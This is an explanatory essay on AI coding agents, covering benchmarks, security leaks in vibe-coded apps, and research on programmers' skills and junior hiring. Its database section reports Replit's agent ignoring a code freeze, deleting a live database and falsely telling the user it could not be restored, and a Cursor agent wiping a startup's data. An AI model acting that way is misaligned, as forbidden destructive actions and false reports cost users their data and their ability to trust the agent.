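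When the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Grok 4.7, from the company that now owns Cursor, scored 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

The benchmark may also be stricter than real projects. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project adopted, partly because Cognition's reviewers repeatedly found subtle problems in the originals. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how good work is defined, although its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%. Still, the results suggest that the best models of late 2026 often miss things an experienced maintainer would ask for.

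### The rsync update

The users who blamed Claude for their broken rsync backups in May 2026 were in effect reviewing the code after its release. *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'* (Page, 2026) reported that the update, version 3.4.3, fixed several security holes. Andrew Tridgell denied that he had handed the work over to AI, writing that he "did not just vibe-code" the conversion of rsync's tests to Python. In the post, which OSnews quotes, he explained that he had turned to AI because he could no longer keep up with a flood of AI-generated security reports. He was retired and would rather have been sailing, and the extra tests and defences the reports called for were a huge amount of work.

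His account makes careless vibe coding less likely, but the AI-assisted changes may still have caused the failures. Claude's name on them isn't proof that they did, because security fixes often make a program refuse things it used to allow, and that can break people's backups whoever writes the code. To settle the matter, someone would have to trace each failure to the change that caused it and judge whether a careful reviewer would have caught the problem. If the users' reports are right, whatever tests rsync had at the time also missed the faults, which supports Tridgell's view that it needed more tests.

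## Non-programmers as builders, and programmers' skills

The rsync users complained because their backups had stopped working. A security hole, like the one in the online shop that exposed customers' addresses, usually doesn't cause such an obvious failure, so people who can't read code are unlikely to notice it. Professional programmers could have much the same problem if they lose the ability to read code or never learn to.

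### A flaw that doesn't show on the screen

Imagine a dog groomer who asks an AI tool for a booking site. Customers log in and see their phone number and next appointment. Those details sit in a database run by another company, and each customer's browser fetches them from there directly. When customer 17 opens her page, her browser sends the first request below. Anyone who knows how to use a browser's developer tools can copy it and send the second one instead, which asks for every customer's record:

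```
select * from customers where customer_id = 17
select * from customers
```

What the database sends back depends on its access rule. In simplified form, the rule might be either of these:

```
allow reading a row if true
allow reading a row if customer_id = the logged-in customer
```

With "if true", any visitor can read the whole table. The groomer tests the site by logging in as a customer and sees the right appointment under either rule, so she has no reason to suspect a problem.

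*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports this kind of flaw in apps made with Lovable, a Swedish service that builds websites from typed requests. Lovable's apps typically store their data with a company called Supabase. In March 2025, Matt Palmer noticed that one of them, which turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, exposed the email addresses of about 500 users to anyone. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited 1,645 apps in Lovable's own showcase and changed their database requests to retrieve all the data. It worked on 170 of them, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a paid service.

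The script looked only at homepages, so it would have missed anything behind a login. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, points out that Palmer works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. But another engineer independently found the same weakness that April and said it took 47 minutes to uncover strangers' debts and home addresses.

Palmer says Lovable at first denied there was a problem. In April it added a security scanner, but the scanner checked only whether an access rule existed, so a rule that says "if true" would pass. A month later Palmer added a record marked as paid to the LinkedIn site without paying. Lovable conceded that its security was not yet as good as it wanted. It also disputes the official record of the flaw, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting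 their apps' data. That argument is hard to reconcile with its promise, which Albergotti quotes, to keep apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security".

Cursor's users have run into similar trouble. *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes how the founder of a paid service called Enrichlead advertised in March 2025 that he had built it with Cursor and no handwritten code. Within two days attackers were using API keys he had left exposed and getting around his paywall, and he soon shut the service down. The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had also said he didn't write a single line of its code. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's database had no access rule of this kind and exposed 1.5 million access tokens.

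These cases show that the flaw recurs but not how common it is. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit and two other services, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. That is a little over 1%, far below Palmer's 10%, but the two counts measure different things, and many of the 380,000 items may have held nothing worth stealing.

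### When the agent deletes the data

An agent can also do damage without writing any bad code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but it did when he tried.

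The freeze was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow, and Replit evidently had no way to enforce it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced a planning mode in which the agent can't touch the code. He also promised to separate the development database from the live one. Replit's documentation now describes this separation, with the agent's sessions using the development database. This protects the live database better than a sterner instruction would, because it works even when the agent makes a mistake.

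In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of chaos. The data has since been restored. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the systems around it. His hosting company kept the data and its backups in the same place and let a single command erase both without asking for confirmation. Reading every diff would not have prevented the loss, because the agent caused it by running a command, not by writing code. Someone with experience running servers might have kept a backup elsewhere.

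### Code that works and code that is secure

Several research groups now score agents' code separately for whether it works and whether it is secure. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) present the broadest of these tests in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They started with 150 real security holes, removed the faulty code from each project and asked agents to write it again. They made three tasks from each hole, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a whole section of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and tried to attack it.

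Six leading models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%.

An agent's own tests can miss security flaws. In one failed attempt, the model Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports user-uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used a file reader that, by default, lets an uploaded file determine which code the program loads. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed.

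The agents were best at avoiding faults that careful coding tends to prevent anyway, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They did much worse when security depended on a policy nobody had stated. Across the six models, 18.3% of attempts at access-control tasks were working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks about which data to withhold. The groomer's booking site needs this kind of policy, and a builder who has never heard of access rules won't ask for one.

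Asking for security in general terms helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and nearly as much of its code worked as before. Two other models improved by 15 to 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly improved. The sentence is well worth adding, but more than half the tasks still failed with it.

These percentages don't apply to software in general. The researchers chose places where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, and favoured the harder ones, so the original human code failed every security test by design. In the audit of failed attempts, models sometimes reproduced the flawed original from memory. An ordinary app has plenty of code without such pitfalls, though a single vulnerability can be enough for an attacker.

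Models may have made some progress on security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with older models in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* Their best setup, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code on 57% of tasks, and about a fifth of that code was secure. In the newer test, a little over a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but models' ability to write working code seems to have improved much faster than their ability to write secure code.

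### What non-programmers have managed

Lemkin went back to vibe coding after losing his database. According to SaaStr, by about the end of 2025 he had built more than ten apps without writing traditional code, and people had used them over 750,000 times. These are his own figures, and heavy use doesn't show that an app is secure. But they suggest use well beyond Roose's "software for one", and they are evidence that someone without a developer can make more than toys.

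Lemkin's apps took much more work than the advertising suggests. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* recommends allowing about a month for each app and spending 60% of that time on testing. It names security as the biggest risk for commercial apps. Lemkin also knows the software business well, so a shopkeeper with the same tools might have less success.

Toolmakers have tried to supply some of the missing expertise. Cursor offers Bugbot, an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to code. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, Lovable has brought in the security firm Aikido to test its users' apps with automated attacks, but its security troubles continued after 2025.

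Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to think a second model would help. At least one of their six models succeeded on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. However, they counted successful attempts at writing code and did not test whether one model would catch another's mistakes. Someone would also have to tell an automatic reviewer who is supposed to see which records. The groomer knows her customers shouldn't see each other's phone numbers and could say so in plain English, but she has to realize that she needs to.

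### Three claims about lost skill

Lemkin spent most of his time checking what the agent had made, and critics worry that programmers who rely on agents will become worse at checking. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. In arguments about AI and programming, the word covers three claims: that experienced programmers get out of practice, that beginners never learn, and that firms stop hiring beginners. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a firm might stop hiring juniors even if they are learning well.

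The evidence on experienced programmers is the weakest. Michels and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey of 319 people in various office jobs, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. A single survey can't show that anyone's ability declined, and people who already think less critically may trust AI more. Programmers' own impressions aren't much better evidence, since programmers in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed.

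### Learning an unfamiliar library

The evidence on learning is better. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment, run at Anthropic, with 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once, such as run a timer while it fetches data.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, working as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and supply the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind Trio.

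The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them without AI.

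The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors. Those who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which is probably how they learned. Within the AI group, scores varied enormously with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
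| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages with no comment resembles the approach in the last row, where people learned least and took longest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with.

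Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less. The experiment therefore shows what happens when working programmers encounter something new, but hardly tests the claim that beginners never learn. InfoQ (2026) reports a related objection from the programmer Tom Smykowski, who argued that learning a library is not the same as learning to program.

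The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because typing a good question at least makes people think about the problem. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

Other trials suggest that AI doesn't have to impede learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. In a larger set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

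*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the same pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Here too, people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. Still, the results mostly suggest that asking for explanations is better for learning than asking for answers, and a vibe coder in the strict sense asks only for answers.

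### Whether firms still hire beginners

The main figures on junior hiring, reported by Michels and colleagues, come from the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell 16% relative to others, after the researchers accounted for shocks that hit whole firms.

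The peak coincides with the launch of ChatGPT, so AI is an obvious possible cause of the decline, but ChatGPT was not a coding agent in 2022, and Cursor's agent arrived two years into the decline. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Controlling for shocks to whole firms accounts for part of this, but not if a firm short of money stops hiring before it lays anyone off, because a hiring freeze most affects people looking for their first job.

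Firms may also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do juniors' work soon, whether or not it can yet. In that case AI would be causing the decline without having replaced anyone. The data end in September 2025, before the improvement in agents that changed Karpathy's mind about using them for serious work, so they don't capture any effect the improved agents have had on hiring.

Michels and colleagues warn that firms that stop training juniors would have no senior developers in five to ten years. The warning assumes that these firms will still need senior developers for the same work, which many enthusiasts for agents would dispute.

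### Whether the needed skill is moving

Those enthusiasts reply that programmers are losing a skill they no longer need. On this view, the valuable work is now specifying what a program should do and checking that it does, as in Karpathy's agentic engineering. Forgetting the exact spelling of a Python command may matter as little as forgetting how to do long division quickly. Shen and Tamkin partly agree, and left code-writing questions out of their quiz because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors.

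Employers seem to want people who can use AI. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience reviewed pairs of invented CVs for three kinds of job, including software engineer. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. This doesn't show that AI skills can replace knowing how to program.

But specifying and checking are skills too, and people may learn them partly by writing code. The programmers who used AI trailed the others most at finding errors, which is a large part of checking. Writing code can also help people learn what to specify, since someone who has built an access rule by hand and got it wrong knows to ask for one.

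Toolmakers offer a possible compromise. Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small, important pieces of the program for the user to write, and ChatGPT has a study mode that asks guiding questions. Both existed before Shen and Tamkin's experiment, and Michels and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether either closes the gap in understanding.

No one knows how long the gap lasts, either. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes of the task, and the whole session took about an hour. Michels and colleagues found no study that shows whether people's understanding recovers once they stop using AI, keeps declining over years of use, or settles at a lower level. If it recovers, a programmer who needs to read code again can catch up with some practice, but firms could end up as dependent on agents as Ronacher fears if it keeps declining.
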